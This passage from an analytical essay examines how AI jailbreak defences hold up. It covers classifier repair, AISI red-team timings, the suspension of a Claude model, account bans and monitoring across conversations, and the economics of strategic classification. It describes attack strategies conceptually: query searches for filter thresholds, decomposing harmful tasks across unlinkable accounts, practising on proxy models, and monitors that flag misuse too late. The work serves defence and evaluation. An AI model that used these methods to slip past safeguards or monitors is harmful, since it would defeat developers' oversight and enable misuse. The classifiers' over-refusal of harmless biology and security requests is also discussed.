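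Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although Anthropic says that deploying a new classifier can take days. Most of the delay in responding to a jailbreak would therefore come from discovering it and releasing the repair, and very little from retraining.

The repair also raised the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this. Without that correction, many repairs of this kind could leave a company with a classifier that biologists can't use.

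Based on results like these, Anthropic predicted that its defences would become more robust as it repaired them. It also expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If a repair takes four days, keeping to one day in ten requires an average of at least about 36 days between a repair and the next public jailbreak. If a repair takes one day, nine days are enough. The prediction can therefore hold even if people keep finding jailbreaks, as long as Anthropic fixes them much faster than people publish new ones.

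Anthropic also warned that some attacks would bypass this kind of repair completely and require other forms of protection, and later testing confirmed this.

### A redesign and four rounds of testing

Cunningham and colleagues identified two families of attack that got past the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. Both exploited a design in which one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer. Retraining could not solve this, because each classifier would still see only half of the conversation. In Littlestone's terms, none of the candidate rules was correct, so a learner could keep making mistakes however long it trained.

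The researchers therefore introduced the exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation, and then reduced the compute it needed. They paid people to attack four systems, starting with the old one. They counted each jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | Jailbreaks that answered more than five questions | Queries per jailbreak | Ordinary traffic refused |
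|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe screening first | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement came from the exchange classifier, which roughly doubled the number of queries per jailbreak. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours, and one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Both systems were set to refuse the same share of a standard collection of ordinary conversations, so the exchange classifier did not do better merely by refusing more.

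Cunningham and colleagues took their standard input classifier and, without any special training, let it read the model's answers too. The improvement is therefore evidence for attacking a system and fixing what fails, but not for retraining on the jailbreaks that attackers find, because retraining alone would not have led to this change.

The differences between the three newer systems could easily be due to chance. If the final system were only as strong as the exchange classifier, attackers would find an average of 1.75 jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none almost half the time. The three newer systems together had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. If all four were equally strong, a gap that large in favour of the newer ones would arise about one time in 22. So the redesign probably helped, but these counts are not enough to tell whether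 the system kept improving afterwards.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The four systems guarded different versions of Claude, and starting with the third system, the researchers used new questions and a new payment scheme. The attackers may also have become more skilled between rounds, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are.

Anthropic's headline figure for refusals is an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the classifiers of early 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. But the old design in the table refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so much of the improvement may have come before the redesign.

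In 1,736 hours of testing on the final system, no attacker found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Similarly, in the third system's bounty programme, no jailbreak got answers to every question that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Most people failed and a few well-equipped experts succeeded, which fits well with the view that hardening raises the effort a jailbreak takes.

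Successful attacks could also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had beaten the old design, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They treat the gap between 49% and 32% as a warning, because an attacker who keeps searching may find a method that lowers the score even less.

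These tests give weaker support to the convergence view. Jailbreaks became rarer while refusals stayed low, as it predicts, but most of the change came in one step. If the repairs were converging, attackers would find less and less over several further repairs.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has attacked models from most of the leading companies. In his 2025 talk on that work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in just over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort, but adds that the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber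 request in the test.

The 10-minute figure measures something different from the seven-hour and six-hour figures. Davies's team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes include almost no searching. The three figures together are therefore weak evidence that defences improved enormously and then stopped improving.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because the company had concentrated its safeguards on biology. GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak in cybersecurity. Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart in that domain, so its safeguards could be stronger than ones that took seven hours to break in an easier domain.

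The attackers were improving too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks easier to find. If a model that held out for six hours in April faced better tools, its defences may have been much stronger than those of a model that lasted seven hours the year before.

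Luck also affects a single result. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. The times needed to break two equally strong models would then differ by a factor of two or more in two out of three comparisons, so the difference between six and seven hours is not evidence that one model is stronger. A factor of 42 or more, as between seven hours and 10 minutes, would arise by chance in only about one comparison in 21. Measuring progress properly would require the same people to attack an old and a new version with the same tools and requests.

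Davies calls hours a rough measure, but he argues that the progress is real and that companies achieved it through deliberate work on safeguards. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. More capable models were a little harder to break, but not close to 40 times harder.

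Attacks succeeded against every model in AISI's record, as the pessimists predict, and Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers. But an attack that once took minutes now takes an expert team most of a working day, which is hard to explain for pessimists who expect repairs to make no difference.

GPT-5.5 could have been a direct test of repair. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI reported the jailbreak, but AISI could not check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem.

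### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most public repair so far began with a dispute over whether Claude Fable 5's safeguards needed much repair. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and gave only selected partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

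Its tests before release partly supported this. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. In Anthropic's automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

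AISI's experts got further. According to CNAS, they developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. Soon after the release, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a jailbreak, so both sides of such a dispute can be right by their own definitions.

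The more serious report came from Amazon. CNAS writes that US officials learned within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. By CNAS's account, the government acted because Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The department had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

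The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

The administration and Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently. The administration emphasised that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, and officials had apparently heard that it yielded information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

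Anthropic published a fuller account on June 30. It had tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model the company tested could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is a strong argument that the researchers obtained nothing dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives its lowest grade to jailbreaks that add nothing to attackers' existing tools. But the company's description of the incident as routine defensive work is less convincing, because its own list of what the classifiers should block puts exploit development in a high-risk category. Showing that weaker models could match these results also doesn't establish what a determined attacker might have obtained with the same technique,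 though Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. The government lifted its controls on June 30.

When users regained access the next day, Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days, about twice the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for adjusting a classifier. Part of that time went to reviewing the evidence and negotiating with the government, so the length of the outage doesn't measure how long the repair took.

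The 99% figure also doesn't show whether the repair generalises. Anthropic gave no success rate for altered versions of the technique, and Peng and colleagues found that repairs worked less well against such versions. Some of the 99% may come from blocking more requests of every kind, since the new classifier refused more harmless coding requests than the old one. Both the pessimists and their opponents would expect a company to be able to block one known technique, so the figure isn't evidence for one view over the other.

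Anthropic maintained throughout that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and detect successful attacks quickly. To help with detection, it began requiring Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, even though this hurt its relations with them.

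The suspension showed that a company takes a practical risk when it accepts safeguards that let through minor jailbreaks, because a government can treat even one as grounds for suspending the model. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. That is probably true if every narrow jailbreak counts, since AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

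### Later models

Anthropic has since changed what its classifiers allow. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the new safeguards target the same risky exchanges as before, but the model is now allowed to look for some kinds of software vulnerability. The main achievement in Amazon's report was getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, which might not require a jailbreak with Fable 5.1.

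This change may be sensible, since people who maintain software need to find its flaws. But it makes the two models hard to compare. If testers report fewer jailbreaks of the newer model, the classifier may have become stronger, or Anthropic may have stopped counting some answers as harmful.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 provides the best evidence for the pessimists. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an analysis by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of pre-launch testing. Some took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By contrast, attacks on the first Constitutional Classifiers often made the guarded model's answers much worse.

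OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. If it did so between rounds, AISI broke a repaired system each time, as the pessimists predict. The result would be more informative if it included the hours each round took, because a rise from two hours to 20, for example, would suggest that the repairs had made the system harder to break.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every candidate jailbreak in Timm and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's safeguards seem to protect the model against cheap attacks that recombine known methods, but not against a specialist team that can invent new ones.

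## Query limits, account bans and monitoring across conversations

The people who tested these classifiers were allowed to keep trying, but an ordinary attacker risks an account ban. How much that risk matters depends on how many attempts a successful jailbreak takes.

### What one attempt reveals

Each blocked-or-allowed answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information. But an attacker who can write a message with any score between 0 and 1 can use these answers to find a filter's secret threshold, halving the range of possible values with each query. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth, and 20 to within a millionth.

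An answer is worth much less if the attacker could have predicted it. If a strong classifier blocks 999 attempts in every 1,000, each attempt reveals on average only

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

The attacker then needs nearly 90 attempts to learn as much as they would from one attempt with a 50% chance of success. Attackers therefore learn little from each attempt against a classifier that rarely fails, so patching could slow them down even if holes remain.

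### Disguising spam by trial and error

Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knew the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by sending test messages. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and he can test any others he likes. He also has an ideal message *x**, the one that would sell best. Sending a different message *x* costs him

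*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · |*x*ᵢ − *x**ᵢ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. He wants an allowed message whose cost is within some factor *k* of the lowest possible. The theorems ask whether he can always find one with a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Lowd and Meek's main results are about linear filters, which block a message if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If the features vary continuously, the spammer can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes, because the lowest-cost disguise changes only one feature. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold. Changing one feature removes 3 points per unit at a cost of 2, and changing another removes 2 points per unit at a cost of 1. Using only the first feature would cost 4, using only the second would cost 3, and any mixture would cost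 something in between. The spammer therefore only has to find the feature with the most weight relative to its cost.

Words are harder, because a word is either in the message or not, and the spammer can't measure its weight by changing it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that working out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient method is known. But the spammer can evade the filter without knowing this about every word. If all changes count equally, he can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of queries.

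To see how many queries this takes in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. They then ran a simulated spammer 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The medians were:

| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
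| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguised spam messages changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. A spammer who used only 1,000 common words needed less than a tenth as many queries as one with the whole dictionary, but changed 2 to 11 more words.

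These medians leave out the runs in which the spammer never found a first word that changed the verdict, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. The slowest successful run took almost 6.5 million queries. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could overcome most of these failures and use fewer queries. However, their simulated spammer could send any number of test messages without losing his account.

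### Why the theorems don't settle the matter for neural networks

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to classifiers whose blocked or allowed region is convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, as do anomaly detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

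If the blocked region is convex and costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's formula, the attacker needs at most 2*DL* queries, where *D* is the number of features and *L* is the number of halvings needed to estimate the lowest cost to the desired precision. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the attacker initially knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000. Seven halvings, or at most 14,000 queries, are enough to find an evasion within 10% of the lowest cost. Getting within 1% takes ten halvings, or at most 20,000 queries. No method can guarantee either result with fewer than 1,000 queries.

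The attacker does much worse under other assumptions. If only the allowed region is convex, the number of queries Nelson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly as *D*⁵, which is about 10^15 for 1,000 features, although a better method may exist. If the blocked region is convex but the attacker measures changes to the original input by straight-line distance, no method can guarantee an evasion within twice the smallest change needed using fewer than about 10^62 queries. But many attackers would settle for any disguise that works, even if it changes the input far more than necessary.

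A neural jailbreak classifier probably fits none of these cases. Its blocked region can have dents, holes and separate pieces, so a test in one place may reveal little about another. Lowd and Meek give the extreme example of a filter that allows only two messages. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing, and 100 yes-or-no features allow about 10^30 possible messages. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) cites a broader theorem by Vorobeychik and Li that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier that can be learned efficiently. The theorem may not apply to neural networks, because there is no general proof that training one is efficient, even though it usually works.

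The theorems also assume that the attacker knows the features and can set each one directly. A jailbreaker can only write text, without knowing what features the network will derive from it. Nelson and colleagues list this among the obstacles to a real attack, along with noisy or partly hidden answers. A jailbreak must also get a useful reply from the guarded model. The theorems assume, too, that the classifier never changes. Lowd and Meek wondered whether what a spammer learned about a filter would still be useful after the filter was retrained. These differences make a real search harder, but they don't establish a minimum number of queries for a jailbreak.

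### What account bans add to the price

Real attacks are a better guide to how many queries an attacker needs. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries, costing about $210. The attack ran on accounts exempt from bans.

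The average query cost at most 0.05 cents, so usage charges would hardly limit such a search. The expertise required was a bigger obstacle. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also expects an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

An illustrative calculation shows how much bans could matter. Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and the company closes an account after 20 flags. The attacker needs

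330,000 / 20 = 16,500 accounts.

At $5 each, the accounts cost $82,500, 250 times the $330 AISI spent on queries. Only the number of queries in this calculation was measured. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, bans raise *c*, the cost of a unit of search effort, so the company can test and repair more slowly and still deter the same attacker.

Closing accounts after five flags would raise the cost to $330,000, but it would ban many innocent users. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a customer who sent 10,000 harmless requests would get five flags on average. If flags fell at random, that customer would have a 56% chance of reaching a limit of five and about a one in three million chance of reaching a limit of 20.

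In practice, however, some users are more likely than others to trigger false positives. In Anthropic's 2025 test of rapid repair, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. A biologist who asked 100 questions like these could expect to exceed even the limit of 20. A company that closes accounts automatically therefore needs a way to recognise such users, or a person to review their cases.

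### Looking for patterns across conversations

Bans based on flags don't take into account the queries that the classifier lets through. Batch-level monitoring can use those queries too, because a weak sign of an attack becomes convincing when it appears often enough. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts have some odd feature, compared with 5% of the prompts people send while searching for a jailbreak. One odd prompt is poor evidence of an attack. But 1,000 harmless prompts would contain about 10 odd ones, give or take 3, while 1,000 prompts from a jailbreak search would contain about 50.

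An attacker can delay detection by mixing in harmless prompts, but can't prevent it if the monitor can put enough of the attacker's prompts in the same batch. If only one prompt in ten belongs to the search, a batch of 1,000 contains about 14 odd ones instead of the usual 10, which could easily be chance. A batch of 100,000 would contain about 1,400 instead of the usual 1,000, give or take 31, which is too large a difference to plausibly be chance.

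Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, responds to AISI's advice to monitor in batches. It describes a test that compares the guarded model's internal activity on incoming prompts with its activity on attack-free prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

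A monitor can also track each user separately. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, the problem that Glukhov and colleagues said a filter on single conversations can't solve. The monitor stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and used a language model to judge them together. The study measured how often a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The larger of two models scored 0.71 when it judged prompts singly and 0.86 when it judged the stored prompts together. The smaller improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in many harmless questions still caused far more false alarms.

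Monitors can also detect misuse too late to prevent it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that read an AI agent's whole conversation. When a user had split a harmful task into steps, the monitors scored 0.95 on the same scale. But none of the 17 set-ups was good at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. If the agent is sending stolen passwords to an attacker, a correct verdict afterwards can't stop the attacker from getting them, although the company can still ban the user.

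Monitoring also provides data for patching the classifier. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) covers ten months of real conversations and finds that detectors trained only once eventually fail as jailbreaks change. Retraining a detector every week on recent traffic, using its own outputs as labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

The largest public example of monitoring across accounts concerns copying a model, not jailbreaking it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times. Synchronised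 timing and shared payment methods helped reveal one campaign, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace all three.

So a company can link accounts that were made to look unrelated, though it may take a while. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, about 20 times as many as in AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers. A jailbreak search should be easier to notice because the classifier flags many of its queries. But the evidence is one-sided, since Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it detected.

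### Spreading the work over many accounts

The same report is less encouraging about bans. Services that resell access to Claude replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, more than the 16,500 in the illustrative calculation, and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A state or a large criminal group could probably pay for such a network, but an amateur probably couldn't.

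Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that there is a limit on monitoring when the company can't connect an attacker's accounts. They compare two situations in which the company sees the same harmless-looking requests from the same accounts. In one, a single person collects the answers and combines them into something harmful, while in the other the answers go to unrelated people. A monitor that has only the requests and accounts to go on has to treat both situations alike, so it can block the attacker only by also blocking people with legitimate reasons to ask.

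Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 harmful programming tasks. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy reliably stopped the attacks within these limits. Under favourable conditions, one policy stopped every attack on the first attempt, but a single retry raised the attackers' success rate to almost 99%. One policy, modelled on an existing design, grouped similar requests from different accounts and asked a language model to judge the suspicious groups, but it blocked nothing at the settings that met the limits.

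These attacks are harder to detect than a long search for a jailbreak, because each one needs only a few requests and every request is acceptable on its own. Sun and colleagues also constructed the traffic, so their results don't show how often real attackers could hide this well. Still, they are a good reason not to expect monitoring to stop someone who can already divide a harmful task into harmless parts.

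Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs better evidence of who is behind each account, or has to make new accounts and retries expensive. Identity checks can do both. If they raised the price of an account from $5 to $50, the accounts in the illustrative calculation would cost $825,000. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, the types that people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited most often, but it gives no figures for the effect.

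Identity checks keep out some legitimate users, such as people without suitable documents and those who don't want their names attached to medical or political questions. Monitoring also requires the company to keep conversations long enough to compare them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so if an attacker spread 660,000 queries evenly over a year, it would have only about 54,000 of them on record at any time. Keeping data longer would help, but a breach of the company's systems would then expose more private conversations.

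An attacker can also do much of the search on another model, where the company can't see it. If 99% of the search in the illustrative calculation took place elsewhere, the remaining 6,600 queries would require only 165 accounts, costing $825. This works better the more similar the two systems' weaknesses are. The company can't ban attackers from a model they run on their own computers, but it can make its own classifier less like the ones they can practise on.

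Bans and batch-level monitoring are least effective against attacks that need few queries. If an expert finds a jailbreak in 30 attempts and half of them are flagged, those 15 flags don't reach a limit of 20. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend may need only one attempt, and the classifier may not flag it.

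## Committing to a boundary: margins, secrecy and the speed of retraining

If an attacker needs only one attempt, the company has no time to react, so the classifier's boundary has to be in the right place beforehand. The company can work out how far attackers could disguise their requests and make the boundary stricter by that much. How well this works depends on whether the company can keep to the boundary and which side adapts faster.

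### A published classifier and the cost of a disguise

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces a game between a designer and the people the designer wants to classify. In its opening example, pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might select pupils by the number of books at home. Once parents learned of the rule, they could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer predict much.

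The designer moves first by publishing a classifier *f*, which labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with input *x* can then change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), known to both sides, for a payoff of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so a rejected person does best to find the lowest-cost accepted *y* and switch to it only if *c*(*x*, *y*) < 2. The designer wants the final verdict to be correct for the original input *x*.

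Suppose a classifier gives every request a whole-number danger score, and the harmful requests are those that score 60 or more. An answer is worth $20 to anyone who asks, and rewording a request costs $1 for each point it takes off the score. Taking off 20 points would cost as much as the answer is worth, so nobody lowers a score by more than 19 points.

If the company blocks every score from 60 up, attackers whose requests score between 60 and 78 can reword them down to 59 and get through. The company can stop them all by lowering the threshold 19 points, to 41. An attacker at 60 would then have to get down to 40, which costs $20, and so gives up. A harmless user at 59 spends $19 to get down to 40 and gets an answer. The classifier then makes no mistakes, even though attackers know exactly where the boundary is.

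The calculation is easy because all the requests lie on one line. Hardt and colleagues proved a more general result for what they call separable costs, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)).

Here *c*₁ depends only on the starting point and *c*₂ only on the destination. In the example, both are minus the danger score. For costs like these, an efficient algorithm can learn a classifier as close to the best possible one as the designer likes. This holds even if the correct rule is too complicated to learn efficiently, because people's changes to their inputs smooth out the complications.

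Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under this assumption, for any two inputs, at least one can be changed into the other for free, and calls this unrealistic. It seems unrealistic for jailbreaks too, because switching from one way of disguising a request to another would usually take some work, and so would switching back.

Without this assumption, the best boundary can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, no efficient algorithm can always get extremely close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, is hard to find. But both results concern worst cases, and the first doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm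 that always gets within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy.

An approximate cost function may be enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues used one to test their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

### Who pays for the margin

In the example, the stricter threshold costs the company nothing, but harmless users pay up to $19 for answers they used to get for free. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden, defined as the lowest cost of being accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves to be accepted.

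Suppose 1% of harmless requests fall on each score from 41 to 59, and the rest score lower.

| Lowest score blocked | Harmful scores that still get through | Social burden per harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 to 78 | $0 |
| 50 | 60 to 68 | $0.55 |
| 41 | none | $1.90 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general if looking worse takes no effort and looking better takes more effort the larger the improvement. Any classifier that is more accurate than one designed without gaming in mind then also imposes a higher social burden. The Stackelberg threshold, 41 in this example, is the most accurate and the most burdensome of the sensible choices. A threshold of 40 would stop no more attackers, but harmless users at 59 would start to give up.

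They argue that an institution should usually choose something in between. In the table, a threshold of 50 stops more than half of the harmful scores that used to get through, while imposing less than a third of the full burden. That would be a good trade-off for a spam filter. If the harmful requests were about biological weapons, a company could reasonably choose 41.

The burden also falls unevenly. If rewording costs some people $2 a point instead of $1, they can afford only nine points, and at a threshold of 41 their harmless requests between 50 and 59 get no answer. People who write in a second language might face this higher cost. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in American credit-score data, and proved that under certain conditions the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

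Claude Fable 5's safety margin works in much the same way, except that Anthropic doesn't expect harmless users to reword their requests. The system passes a blocked request to a weaker model, so the user's loss is the difference between the two answers. That loss may be small for very simple questions, which made up some of the early false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model soon answered it normally.

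The loss is greater for professionals. Anthropic has published a list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories, from prohibited to benign, and its classifiers aim to block the first two. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. Security staff do this work every day. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with what authority, and the wording of a request can't establish either. The safety margin mostly covers the third category, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic considers these tasks low-risk but still blocks a large fraction of them.

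Biology had the widest margin at launch because Anthropic would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The August 2026 update let through most everyday health questions and most questions from students. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

A classifier can block fewer harmless requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because the company has moved the boundary. In the second case, attackers don't have to alter a harmful request as much to get it through. Anthropic says its new biology classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but the announcement gives no success rate for jailbreaks against the new version. It is therefore unclear whether the changes that cut diverted requests by 85% also made the classifier easier to jailbreak.

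Identity checks can reduce the burden without moving the boundary. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. Rewording a request may be no harder for an attacker than for a biologist, but a biologist can prove they work in a laboratory much more easily than an impostor can fake it. Suppose harmless users in the example could prove who they were for $1, and faking the proof cost more than $20. The threshold of 41 would still stop every attacker, and the social burden would fall from $1.90 to $0.19.

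### Where jailbreakers differ from applicants

These results depend on disguises being costly. Hardt and colleagues' spammer loses money by disguising a message, because removing the link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. A jailbreaker, however, may be able to reword a request completely and still get the same answer. If rewording cost 10 cents a point instead of $1, an attacker could afford to lower a request's score by 199 points. Scores run only from 0 to 100, so the company would have to block everything.

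Even when rewording is free, a disguise can make the model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with attacks on their older classifiers, and the attacker first has to find one that works. But the attacker pays for that search only once, whereas in strategic classification people pay for each input they change. Suppose it costs $200 to find a disguise that takes 30 points off any request's score. Nobody would pay that for one answer worth $20, but anyone who wanted 11 such answers would profit. The threshold of 41, which was perfect when attackers paid by the point, would then let through harmful requests that originally scored up to 70. A margin that deters people who want a single answer may therefore fail against a universal jailbreak.

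Applicants for a loan or a school place also usually get one decision and then wait a long time for the next, whereas an attacker can try again within seconds. Retrying is pointless in Hardt and colleagues' model because everyone knows the classifier, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Nobody knows a neural network's boundary exactly, so attackers retry to find inputs it misclassifies.

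A company also doesn't know how hard it is for each attacker to disguise a request. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who lacks this kind of information, publishes a new classifier in each round and learns from how people respond. It measures the designer's success by Stackelberg regret, which is the designer's average loss minus the average loss the best fixed classifier would have had, given how people would have responded to it. If the people come from an unchanging population and the regret shrinks towards zero, the designer ends up doing as well as someone who had the missing information from the start. Jailbreaking doesn't fit this setting well, because attackers' tools keep improving and the company misses some successful attacks.

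### Random checks and secret safeguards

A company can commit to a policy without revealing how it will treat any particular conversation. Suppose it has a slow classifier that always recognises an attack but costs $1 per conversation to run. An unchecked attack earns the attacker $20 and costs the company $100. A checked attack costs the attacker $60 in banned accounts and does the company no harm. If the company checks a random share *q* of conversations, an attacker can expect

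20(1 − *q*) − 60*q* = 20 − 80*q*.

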